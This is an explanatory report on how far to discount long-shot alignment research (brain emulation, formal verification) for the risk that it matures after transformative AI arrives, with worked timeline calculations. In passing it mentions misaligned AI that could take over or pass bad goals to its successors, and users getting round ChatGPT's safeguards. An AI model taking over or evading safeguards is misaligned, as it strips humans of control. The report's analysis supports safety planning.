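# Discounting long-shot alignment research for the chance that it arrives too late

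## What does it mean for alignment research to arrive too late?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment in its glossary as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, though the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. Work on behaviour can move quickly. For example, a team that notices a chatbot flattering its users can change the training and soon find out whether the flattery has stopped.

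The backers of a few alignment research programmes hope for a result that would solve a large part of the problem at once, but getting it may take decades. AI will keep advancing in the meantime, and if very powerful systems arrive in ten years, a solution that takes twenty may be useless. Reducing a programme's estimated value to account for this possibility is called discounting for lateness, and researchers disagree about how large the discount should be.

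The deadline for alignment research is usually the arrival of transformative AI, which one glossary defines as AI able to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. The boundary is blurry, and authors draw it in different places. Many forecasts instead concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the same glossary defines as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Short timelines mean expecting it within a few years, and long timelines mean expecting it to take a decade or more.

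A long-shot research programme, or moonshot, has a low chance of success, a very large potential payoff and usually a long duration. Funders can justify backing one by its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

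In most fields, research that arrives late is still useful. A vaccine that takes thirty years instead of fifteen is worse, since people fall ill while they wait, but it still prevents disease from then on. Delay is a bigger problem for alignment research, because developers may build the AI it is supposed to make safe before the research is done.

A result arrives too late if it matures after its deadline. It matures when the people who build or govern AI can use it, which may be years after publication, since somebody still has to adapt the method to real systems and check that it works there. The deadline is the time after which the result can no longer serve its intended purpose. It need not be the day transformative AI arrives, and it can differ between results. A training method has to be ready before developers train the system in question, while a tool for monitoring a running system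 can come somewhat later.

### Three slow programmes

Whole-brain emulation means copying a brain in software so closely that the copy behaves as the original does, and for the same internal reasons. To do this, researchers must be able to record the brain's activity, map its structure, and run the resulting model in a real or simulated body, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong memo, describes the hopes for safety that emulation could be a route to better-aligned transformative AI, or could increase the number of trusted human thinkers during the critical period.

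Brain-like AGI safety is based on a guess about where advanced AI will come from. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human intelligence depends on one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than large language models (the technology behind today's chatbots), and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar. He wants to know how to make such a system safe before anyone builds it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that much of the difficulty lies in designing the reward function, which scores outcomes as good or bad and so shapes what the system learns to pursue.

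Formal-methods research aims at mathematical proofs about what an AI system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, given the world model. David Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has since changed its plans for this line of work.

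The case for such laborious work is that testing can only find the failures that testers look for. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

What counts as maturity differs a good deal between these programmes. An emulation has to be genuine before anyone could trust it as a stand-in for a person, so half a brain map would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

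Formal methods can be developed in parts. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), guarantees can cover just some modules of a system and still reduce how much of it humans must actively control. A proof about one component could therefore be useful well before anyone can prove anything about a whole AI agent, so whether this research arrives in time depends partly on how much of it is ready.

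### The basic argument

The argument for discounting fits on one line:

expected value = chance of success × chance of being in time × payoff

The chance of success is the probability that the programme ever produces the intended result. The chance of being in time is the probability that, if the programme succeeds, the result is ready before the deadline. The payoff is how much better the outcome would be with a timely result than without it.

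Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. One is a long shot that would take 20 years, has a 5 percent chance of working, and would produce 1,000 units of good if it worked. The other would take two years, has a 50 percent chance of working, and would produce 60 units. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters.

| | Long shot | Short project |
|---|---|---|
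| Duration | 20 years | 2 years |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% |
| Payoff if in time | 1,000 | 60 |
| Expected value, ignoring time | 50 | 30 |
| Chance of being in time | 30% | 90% |
| Expected value | 15 | 27 |

If the funder ignores timing, the long shot is worth 50 and the short project 30. Now suppose the long shot has a 30 percent chance of meeting the deadline and the short project a 90 percent chance. The long shot's value falls to 15 and the short project's to 27, so the short project is worth more. The discount for lateness is the share of its value that a project loses this way, which is 70 percent for the long shot and 10 percent for the short project.

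A 70 percent discount doesn't by itself rule out a long shot. It cuts the value to a bit less than a third, and long shots can differ from ordinary projects by far more than that. If the payoff had been 2,000 instead of 1,000, the long shot would have been worth 30 after the discount and won. With a payoff of 1,000, it needs a 54 percent chance of being in time to match the ordinary project. So the funder has to compare the discount with the other numbers, which are usually guesses too. Nobody has a good way of telling whether the payoff is 1,000 or 2,000 for a kind of research that has never succeeded before.

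### Will it work, will it be in time, and is a late result worthless?

Someone who says a slow programme "will never help" may mean that it won't work, that it won't be ready in time, or that it will be useless once it is ready. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

Whether a research programme will work depends on facts about the world and on what people can find out. For emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as unresolved which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or researchers may also have to model the supporting cells and the chemicals that tune neural activity. For formal methods, one obstacle is writing the specification. A rule that an AI must never harm a human needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to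 formalise in general. More time would give researchers more attempts at these problems, but it would not help if the programme cannot work at all.

Whether alignment research arrives in time depends on when it will be ready and when it will be needed, and both dates are uncertain. Someone can therefore expect a line of research to succeed but doubt that it will succeed soon enough. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, but that it is likely a few decades away. On that view, the chance of success is high, and nearly all the doubt about emulation as a safety measure is about whether it will arrive in time. Doubts about time also influenced the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) when it prioritised policy and communications over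 research.

The formula above assumes that a late result is worth nothing, but late results can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The theory came too late for the first bridges but made later ones safer. Late alignment research could help in the same way only if people can recover from early failures and try again. Some of the experts the paper cites fear that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity, and after that a better theory would be no use to anyone.

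Vladimir Nesov makes another case for late work in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could direct capable AI systems to continue it. If he is right, a programme that is unfinished at its deadline may already have done some good.

The fraction of its full value that a result keeps when it comes after the deadline is its residual value. Putting it into the formula takes one extra term:

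expected value = chance of success × (chance of being in time + chance of being late × residual value) × payoff

Suppose late results keep a fifth of their value. The long shot's time factor is then 30 percent plus a fifth of 70 percent, or 44 percent, and its expected value rises from 15 to 22. The short project's expected value rises only from 27 to 27.6, because it is rarely late. If late results keep the same fraction of their value in both projects, the long shot has the higher expected value once that fraction exceeds about 38 percent.

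Confusing the questions also leads to arithmetic mistakes. A researcher who gives her programme a 5 percent chance might mean the chance that it ever works, or the chance that it works before transformative AI arrives. If she means the latter, she has already allowed for lateness, and a funder who multiplies by 30 percent to account for it counts it twice. In the toy case, that mistake alone would lower the long shot from 50 to 15.

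### Why a 20-year programme suffers more than a two-year one

The 90 and 30 percent chances in the toy case are rounded from an assumed 6 percent chance each year that the deadline arrives, given that it hasn't already. A two-year project then has a 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88 percent, chance of finishing in time. For a 20-year programme, the chance is 0.94 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 29 percent. Each extra year removes 6 percent of whatever chance remains. At this rate, the long shot in the toy case would be worth about as much as the short project if it took ten years instead of twenty.

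A constant yearly chance is a simplification, since the probability may be concentrated in particular years. But whatever the distribution, a longer programme faces the risk in every year that a shorter one does, plus the additional years.

Errors about the deadline also affect long programmes more than short ones. If the yearly chance of the deadline arriving doubles from 6 to 12 percent, as someone with shorter timelines might estimate, the two-year project's chance of being in time falls from 88 to 77 percent, which would rarely change a funder's mind. The 20-year programme's chance falls from 29 to about 8 percent, so it loses almost three quarters of its remaining value. Two people with different timelines can therefore agree about nearly every short project and still disagree strongly about a long shot, even if they agree on its scientific prospects.

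Delays in the research itself have a similar effect. If both programmes overrun by half, the short one takes three years and its chance of arriving in time drops from 88 to 83 percent. The long one takes thirty years, and its chance drops from 29 to 16 percent.

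## When is the deadline, and how uncertain is it?

The 6 percent yearly chance in the toy case is invented. To replace it, a funder has to decide which event counts as the deadline and then estimate how likely that event is in each coming year. Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates are sometimes forecasting different events.

### Which event is the deadline?

One candidate for the deadline is the full automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines this as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. It calls an AI system this capable a Superhuman AI Researcher. Such a system could design its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If its goals differed from the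 ones its developers intended, its successors might inherit the problem, so an alignment method would ideally be ready before a company hands its research over to AI.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, instead uses transformative AI, with the added condition that the AI could take over the world if it were misaligned. He chose this threshold because plans that produce results only after it are likely to be severely disrupted.

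Superintelligence is a higher milestone, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project also tracks a slightly lower milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Finally, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the point of no return as the time when, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. He expects people to lose this influence gradually, but thinks it still makes sense to talk about a point.

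The point of no return best fits the meaning of a deadline, but it is also the hardest of these events to forecast. A company can check whether AI does its researchers' work, but whether people could still change course depends on governments and companies as well as the software.

A reader made a similar complaint about Ord's threshold, objecting that people could argue for years over whether AI was able to take over and that forecasts should concern something measurable. Ord agreed that his definition was vague but said he knew of no crisp one that would serve the same purpose, which is to estimate when alignment has to be solved. If forecasters used a measurable event, such as AI being able to replace 99 percent of today's fully remote jobs, they would need a second forecast of how long before or after that event the alignment deadline falls. They could also have trouble with the last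 few jobs, which society might reserve for humans for reasons of legal responsibility.

The events that could count as the deadline may be years apart. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Trevor Levin, in the blog Multiplier, reports a larger gap in the views of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt gives even odds of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but he expects 40 percent of decision importance, the share of consequential choices about AI, to fall after 2036.

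If automated researchers improve AI very quickly, though, the gaps could shrink to months. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence. The gaps therefore depend on how fast AI improves once it does its own research, which nobody has yet observed.

The choice of deadline makes only a modest difference to slow programmes. Suppose transformative AI still has a 6 percent chance of arriving each year, and the point of no return comes four years after it. A 20-year programme will then be in time if transformative AI doesn't arrive for 16 years, so its chance of being in time rises from 29 to 37 percent, but it would still probably be too late.

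### What the forecasts for 2026 looked like

Most published forecasts are probability distributions, even if the press reports a single year. Ord's has a median of 2038, so he thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, which leaves a 10 percent chance of an earlier arrival and a 10 percent chance of a later one.

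Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is known for short timelines. In early 2026 he thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27 percent chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval extended beyond 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes the survey's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

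These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80 percent likely. Including the other 20 percent puts the panel's overall median some way beyond 2050. It falls where the forecast that assumes arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5 percent, since 62.5 percent of 80 percent is 50 percent. This conversion is rough because the dates and the 80 percent are both medians of many people's answers.

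| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Early 2026 | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early 2026 | Most likely year 2028; median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
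| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | Early 2026 | 25% by September 2028; 50% by March 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |

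The 20-year gap between Kokotajlo's median and the panel's probably reflects different expectations about the rate of progress, not different definitions. Kokotajlo's event requires AI as good as the top experts, which is a higher standard than the panel's top tenth of professionals. The panel's cost limit makes its event harder to reach, but probably not by two decades.

Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without stating what would count as AGI. A forecast like that is hard to score and of little use for planning a research programme.

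Forecasts also change. Lifland's median for AI better than top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, after he and his colleagues revised their model. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt also roughly halved his probability of fully automated AI research within three years. By spring 2026 both had shortened their timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

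Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder also moved closer, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company reaches this earlier milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Forecasters' numbers can be less settled than they look. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Greenblatt first called the group's numbers reasonable and placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely, he corrected this to slightly longer timelines and said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

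### Why the most likely year is not the middle of the forecast

Kokotajlo's most likely year (the mode) is earlier than his median because his distribution is skewed to the right. AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and thins out over many decades. Each of those later years has little probability, but together they have a lot, which makes the median later than the mode. The mean, or probability-weighted average date, is later still.

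Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast assigns 28 percent probability to the current American presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that, and 24 percent to everything later. As a rough illustration, if those four blocks are placed at 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2060, the mean is in the late 2030s. Moving the last block to 2100 shifts the mean to the late 2040s but leaves the mode and median unchanged. The mode or median alone can therefore leave out most of what a forecaster believes about the far future.

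Readers easily mistake the most likely date for the whole forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction, and in November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Writing a scenario step by step also tends to produce an early date. If writers always choose the most likely next event, they leave out every long delay that is unlikely at any one step, though some of these delays would probably happen over many steps.

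The long tail also has physical causes. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, growth in computing power and human research labour is likely to slow over time. If AI doesn't arrive during the current rush of investment, each later year may bring less progress, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

The toy case uses a constant yearly chance that AI arrives, which can come close to Ord's median but understates his chance of a much later arrival. At 6 percent a year, the median arrival is about 11 years away, in 2037, close to Ord's 2038. But a constant 6 percent leaves only a 10 percent chance that AI takes longer than 37 years, while Ord gives a 10 percent chance that it takes longer than 100.

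The late tail of a deadline forecast matters most to slow programmes. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2035, but one gives a 5 percent chance that the deadline falls after 2046 and the other gives 25 percent. A programme that would finish in 2046 is five times as likely to be in time on the second forecast. The tail is also the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it, because we can infer much more about the next three years than about the 2040s from trends in current AI systems.

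### The jump in November 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studying internal data and interviewing staff.

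METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. If computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

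Better software in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, and allows for uncertainty by using a software speed-up of two to three times. In her simple economic model, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. She puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If a speed-up of that size compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

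The AI Futures Project then changed its forecast sharply. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Kokotajlo's earlier figure for TED-AI by the end of 2027 was 23 percent, according to a reader's comment on the project's blog. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz quotes him as worrying that humanity might lose control of its future, which would be close to the point of no return, within 3 to 12 months.

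The new dates differ by more than a year depending on the method, even though the people behind them broadly agree with one another. Extending the recent trend in AI's research ability in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, while extending staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched its reading of METR's findings, the median was February 2027.

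METR itself pointed out a serious weakness in the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He added that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

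Others doubted the shorter dates. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

On the other side, the investor and author Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in messy real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected.

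Naam's data and METR's don't directly contradict each other. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's headline number concerns well-defined tests. AI could be improving twice as fast on tests while its usefulness in ordinary work lags behind. Someone choosing between the forecasts mainly has to decide whether test results or usefulness in ordinary work better predicts the automation of research, which is still an open question.

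The leaders of Google DeepMind have shortened their estimates too. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, by which he meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports. In late November his co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.

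Many people moved the same way within a few weeks, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because much of it traces back to one source, the METR report. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single influence on their update, and Cotra's calculation also starts from it. If the hidden evidence turns out to be weaker than METR thought, several forecasts will have to move back together.

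A higher probability of a 2027 deadline hurts a slow programme only if some of that probability came from deadlines the programme would have met. A programme due in 2046 would miss a 2032 deadline anyway, so shifting probability from 2032 to 2027 doesn't change its chance of finishing in time. Evidence that AI speeds up its own development probably shifts some probability from dates like 2032 and some from after 2046.

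### Should a forecast be broad?

Ord advises adopting a broad distribution over timelines, not short or long timelines. He first points out that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, still differ by decades. Someone who is sure of a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is seeing things less clearly. But when two equally good judges disagree, each should expect the other to be seeing more clearly about half the time.

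His other argument is that each expert's own distribution is broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI each forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a simple average of the three would be a reasonable forecast. Kokotajlo's dates have since become later and Erdil's earlier, which has brought their forecasts closer together.

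Planners who take a broad distribution seriously must prepare for an early deadline and also make use of the extra time they might have, rather than pick whichever date they like. Ord compares someone who picks a date this way to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible.

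Greenblatt accepted much of this, including what he took to be the main thesis, but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He argued that work has more leverage, meaning it does more good, in worlds where AI arrives soon, and he also thought those worlds were fairly probable. He put about 25 percent on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He didn't think deferring to other experts should lengthen his timelines by much. Deference would widen his distribution and push its median back a little, he wrote, but it would also raise his probability of very early arrival.

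Greenblatt usually publishes numbers close to what he believes before deferring to anyone, to avoid a cascade in which people adopt each other's views and then mistake the agreement for evidence. Ord's averaging works best with such forecasts, since it counts an opinion twice if one expert has already adopted it from another.

Past accuracy gives some reason to weight forecasters unequally. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This counts against giving the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 full weight. But 18 months is a short test, and someone who is right about next year's AI systems may still be wrong about the 2040s.

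The November jump supports Ord in one respect. Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's findings was less than 4 percent. A group that specializes in this question was overconfident about the near future, and there is little reason to think that anyone is better calibrated further ahead.

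## How is the chance of finishing in time calculated?

Ord thought it was too late for him to write another book until he compared the time a book takes with his forecast for transformative AI. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, publishing it, and a year or more for readers to act on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the project keeps about 80 percent of its expected value even if a late book is worth nothing.

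An option that loses a fifth of its value seldom drops from best to second best because, as Ord notes, a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

Ord could treat the time needed to write a book as known, because people have written many. But nobody has emulated a human brain or proved a powerful AI agent safe, so a funder may be as uncertain about when such a programme would mature as about the deadline.

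### Two uncertain dates

M is the number of years until a programme matures, assuming it succeeds, and T is the number of years until the deadline. The programme is in time if M is smaller than T. Suppose the programme is equally likely to take 10 years or 20, and the deadline has a 6 percent chance of arriving each year, as in the toy case. A 10-year programme would have a 54 percent chance of being in time and a 20-year programme 29 percent. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 41 percent.

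The general formula does the same for every possible duration:

P(M before T) = ∫ f(m) × S(m) dm

Here f(m) is the probability density of M, which is roughly the chance that the programme matures in the year around m. S(m) is the chance that the deadline falls later than m. The integral adds up the product f(m)S(m) over all durations. This form of the formula requires the two dates to be independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probabilities for the other.

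The integral is easiest to solve when both events have a constant yearly chance of happening, as the deadline does in the toy case. If the programme matures at rate a and the deadline arrives at rate b, then f(m) is a × e^(−am) and S(m) is e^(−bm), and the integral comes to

P(M before T) = a / (a + b)

The chance that the programme finishes before the deadline arrives is the programme's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With a deadline rate of 6 percent a year and a programme rate of 5 percent, the programme finishes first 5 times out of 11, or about 45 percent of the time. Doubling both rates leaves this chance unchanged, so general acceleration makes no difference as long as it raises both rates by the same factor.

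A rate of 5 percent a year means that the programme takes 20 years on average, but a programme that takes exactly 20 years has only a 29 percent chance of finishing in time. The constant rate gives a higher chance because it makes success as likely next year as in any later year. That might suit a search for a single insight, which could come at any time, but it doesn't suit whole-brain emulation. Researchers must map a brain before they can emulate it, and nobody expects them to finish next year.

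### Durations that may be wrong by a factor

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, is a more realistic choice for slow research. Errors are multiplicative, so a programme with a median of 15 years is as likely to take more than double that time (30 years) as less than half of it (seven and a half years). The distribution has two parameters, the median and the log-spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With a median of 15 years and a log-spread of 0.6, the programme has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 8 and 27 years, and an 80 percent chance of taking between 7 and 32.

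If M and T are both lognormal and independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve, whose variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The chance of being in time is then

P(M before T) = Φ( (ln median T − ln median M) / √(spread of M² + spread of T²) )

where Φ, the normal distribution function, is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below a given number. Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(−1) is about 16 percent.

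Ord's forecast has a median of 12 years and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. The logarithm of 100/3 is 3.51, and an 80 percent interval covers 2.56 standard deviations, so the forecast's log-spread is about 1.37. The numerator is ln 12 − ln 15, or −0.223, and the denominator is the square root of 0.36 + 1.87, or 1.494. Dividing gives −0.149, which corresponds to a 44 percent chance that the 15-year programme finishes in time.

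Greenblatt's 25 percent and 50 percent dates, September 2028 and March 2031, are about 2.3 and 4.75 years after mid-2026. A quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below its middle, so the log-spread is ln(4.75/2.3) divided by 0.674, or about 1.08. The fraction is now −1.150/1.235 = −0.931, which gives an 18 percent chance of finishing in time. His rounder figures of two and a half and five years also give 18 percent.

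Readers can check these results without the formula by splitting the programme's possible durations into four equally likely groups and taking a typical duration from each.

| Time the programme takes | Chance the deadline is still ahead (Ord) | Chance the deadline is still ahead (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 63% | 34% |
| 12.5 years | 49% | 19% |
| 18 years | 38% | 11% |
| 30 years | 25% | 4% |
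| Average | 44% | 17% |

The average for Greenblatt is one percentage point lower than the exact answer because the four cases leave out the small chance that the programme takes only four or five years. His forecast is for an earlier event than Ord's, so part of the gap between 18 and 44 percent comes from the choice of deadline. Both forecasts were made before the November jump, and taking it into account would lower the figures.

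Ord's forecast doesn't quite fit a lognormal curve. The fitted curve has its 10 percent point at 2 years instead of 3 and its 90 percent point at 69 years instead of 100, and it gives a 26 percent chance of transformative AI within five years, compared with his 1 in 5. A curve with a narrower spread below the median and a wider one above it can match all three of his published dates, and it gives 21 percent within five years. With that curve, the 15-year programme's chance is about 46 percent, so the misfit changes the result by only two points.

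Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also fit lognormal curves to two points of a forecast. They point out that a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile give three possible pairs, and each pair yields a different curve. The median and upper quartile are probably the better pair for slow programmes, whose chance of finishing in time depends on the later part of the forecast.

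### Why comparing medians misleads

Comparing a programme's median finishing time with the median deadline shows whether its chance of finishing in time is above or below 50 percent, but not by how much. The 15-year programme has a 44 percent chance of being in time, though its median is three years later than Ord's median for the deadline. A programme with a median of eight years has only a 61 percent chance. Someone who compared only the medians would drop the first programme as too late and consider the second safe.

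The chance of finishing in time also depends on the spreads. Three forecasters could share Greenblatt's median of 4.75 years and still give the 15-year programme different chances. One with his log-spread of 1.08 would give it 18 percent, one with Ord's wider spread 22 percent, and one who is quite sure of the date, with a log-spread of 0.5, 7 percent.

Uncertainty about how long the research will take also affects the chance of finishing in time. If the programme were certain to take exactly 15 years, its chance would be 14 percent instead of 18 on Greenblatt's forecast. Uncertainty helps a programme that will probably be late, because it can only finish in time if something unusual happens.

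In Multiplier, Trevor Levin gives the example of someone who wants to work on AI policy and is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of work 40 percent more valuable. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median Levin assumes, the person gets seven years of work without the degree, or five years worth 1.4 each with it, which also comes to seven. When Levin spreads the arrival date over four-year blocks, as a forecaster's distribution would, getting the degree is slightly better.

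### When the two dates move together

The calculations so far treat M and T as independent, which they probably aren't. Better AI brings the deadline closer, and it may also help researchers write code, analyse data and check proofs. An economic slump could cut funding for both AI companies and the slow programme. Both effects would make the two dates positively correlated, with research tending to finish earlier when the deadline is earlier.

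Including this in the lognormal formula means subtracting 2 × the correlation × the product of the two log-spreads from the sum under the square root. With a correlation of 0.5 and Greenblatt's forecast, the sum falls from 1.53 to 0.88 and its square root from 1.24 to 0.94. The fraction becomes −1.227, and the programme's chance drops from 18 to about 11 percent.

The chance of finishing in time falls when fast AI progress and fast research go together. The 15-year programme starts about ten years behind, so it needs either an unusually late deadline or unusually quick research to catch up. Under positive correlation, a late deadline usually comes with slow research, which often uses up the extra time, and quick research usually comes with an early deadline.

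Positive correlation helps a programme that is already ahead. On Ord's forecast, a programme with a median of five years and the same log-spread of 0.6 has a 72 percent chance of being in time, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 77 percent. Such a programme is most likely to finish too late if the research is long delayed while AI progress is fast, and positive correlation makes that combination rarer. Correlation hardly matters when the two medians are close. On Ord's forecast, it lowers the 15-year programme's chance only from 44 to 43 percent.

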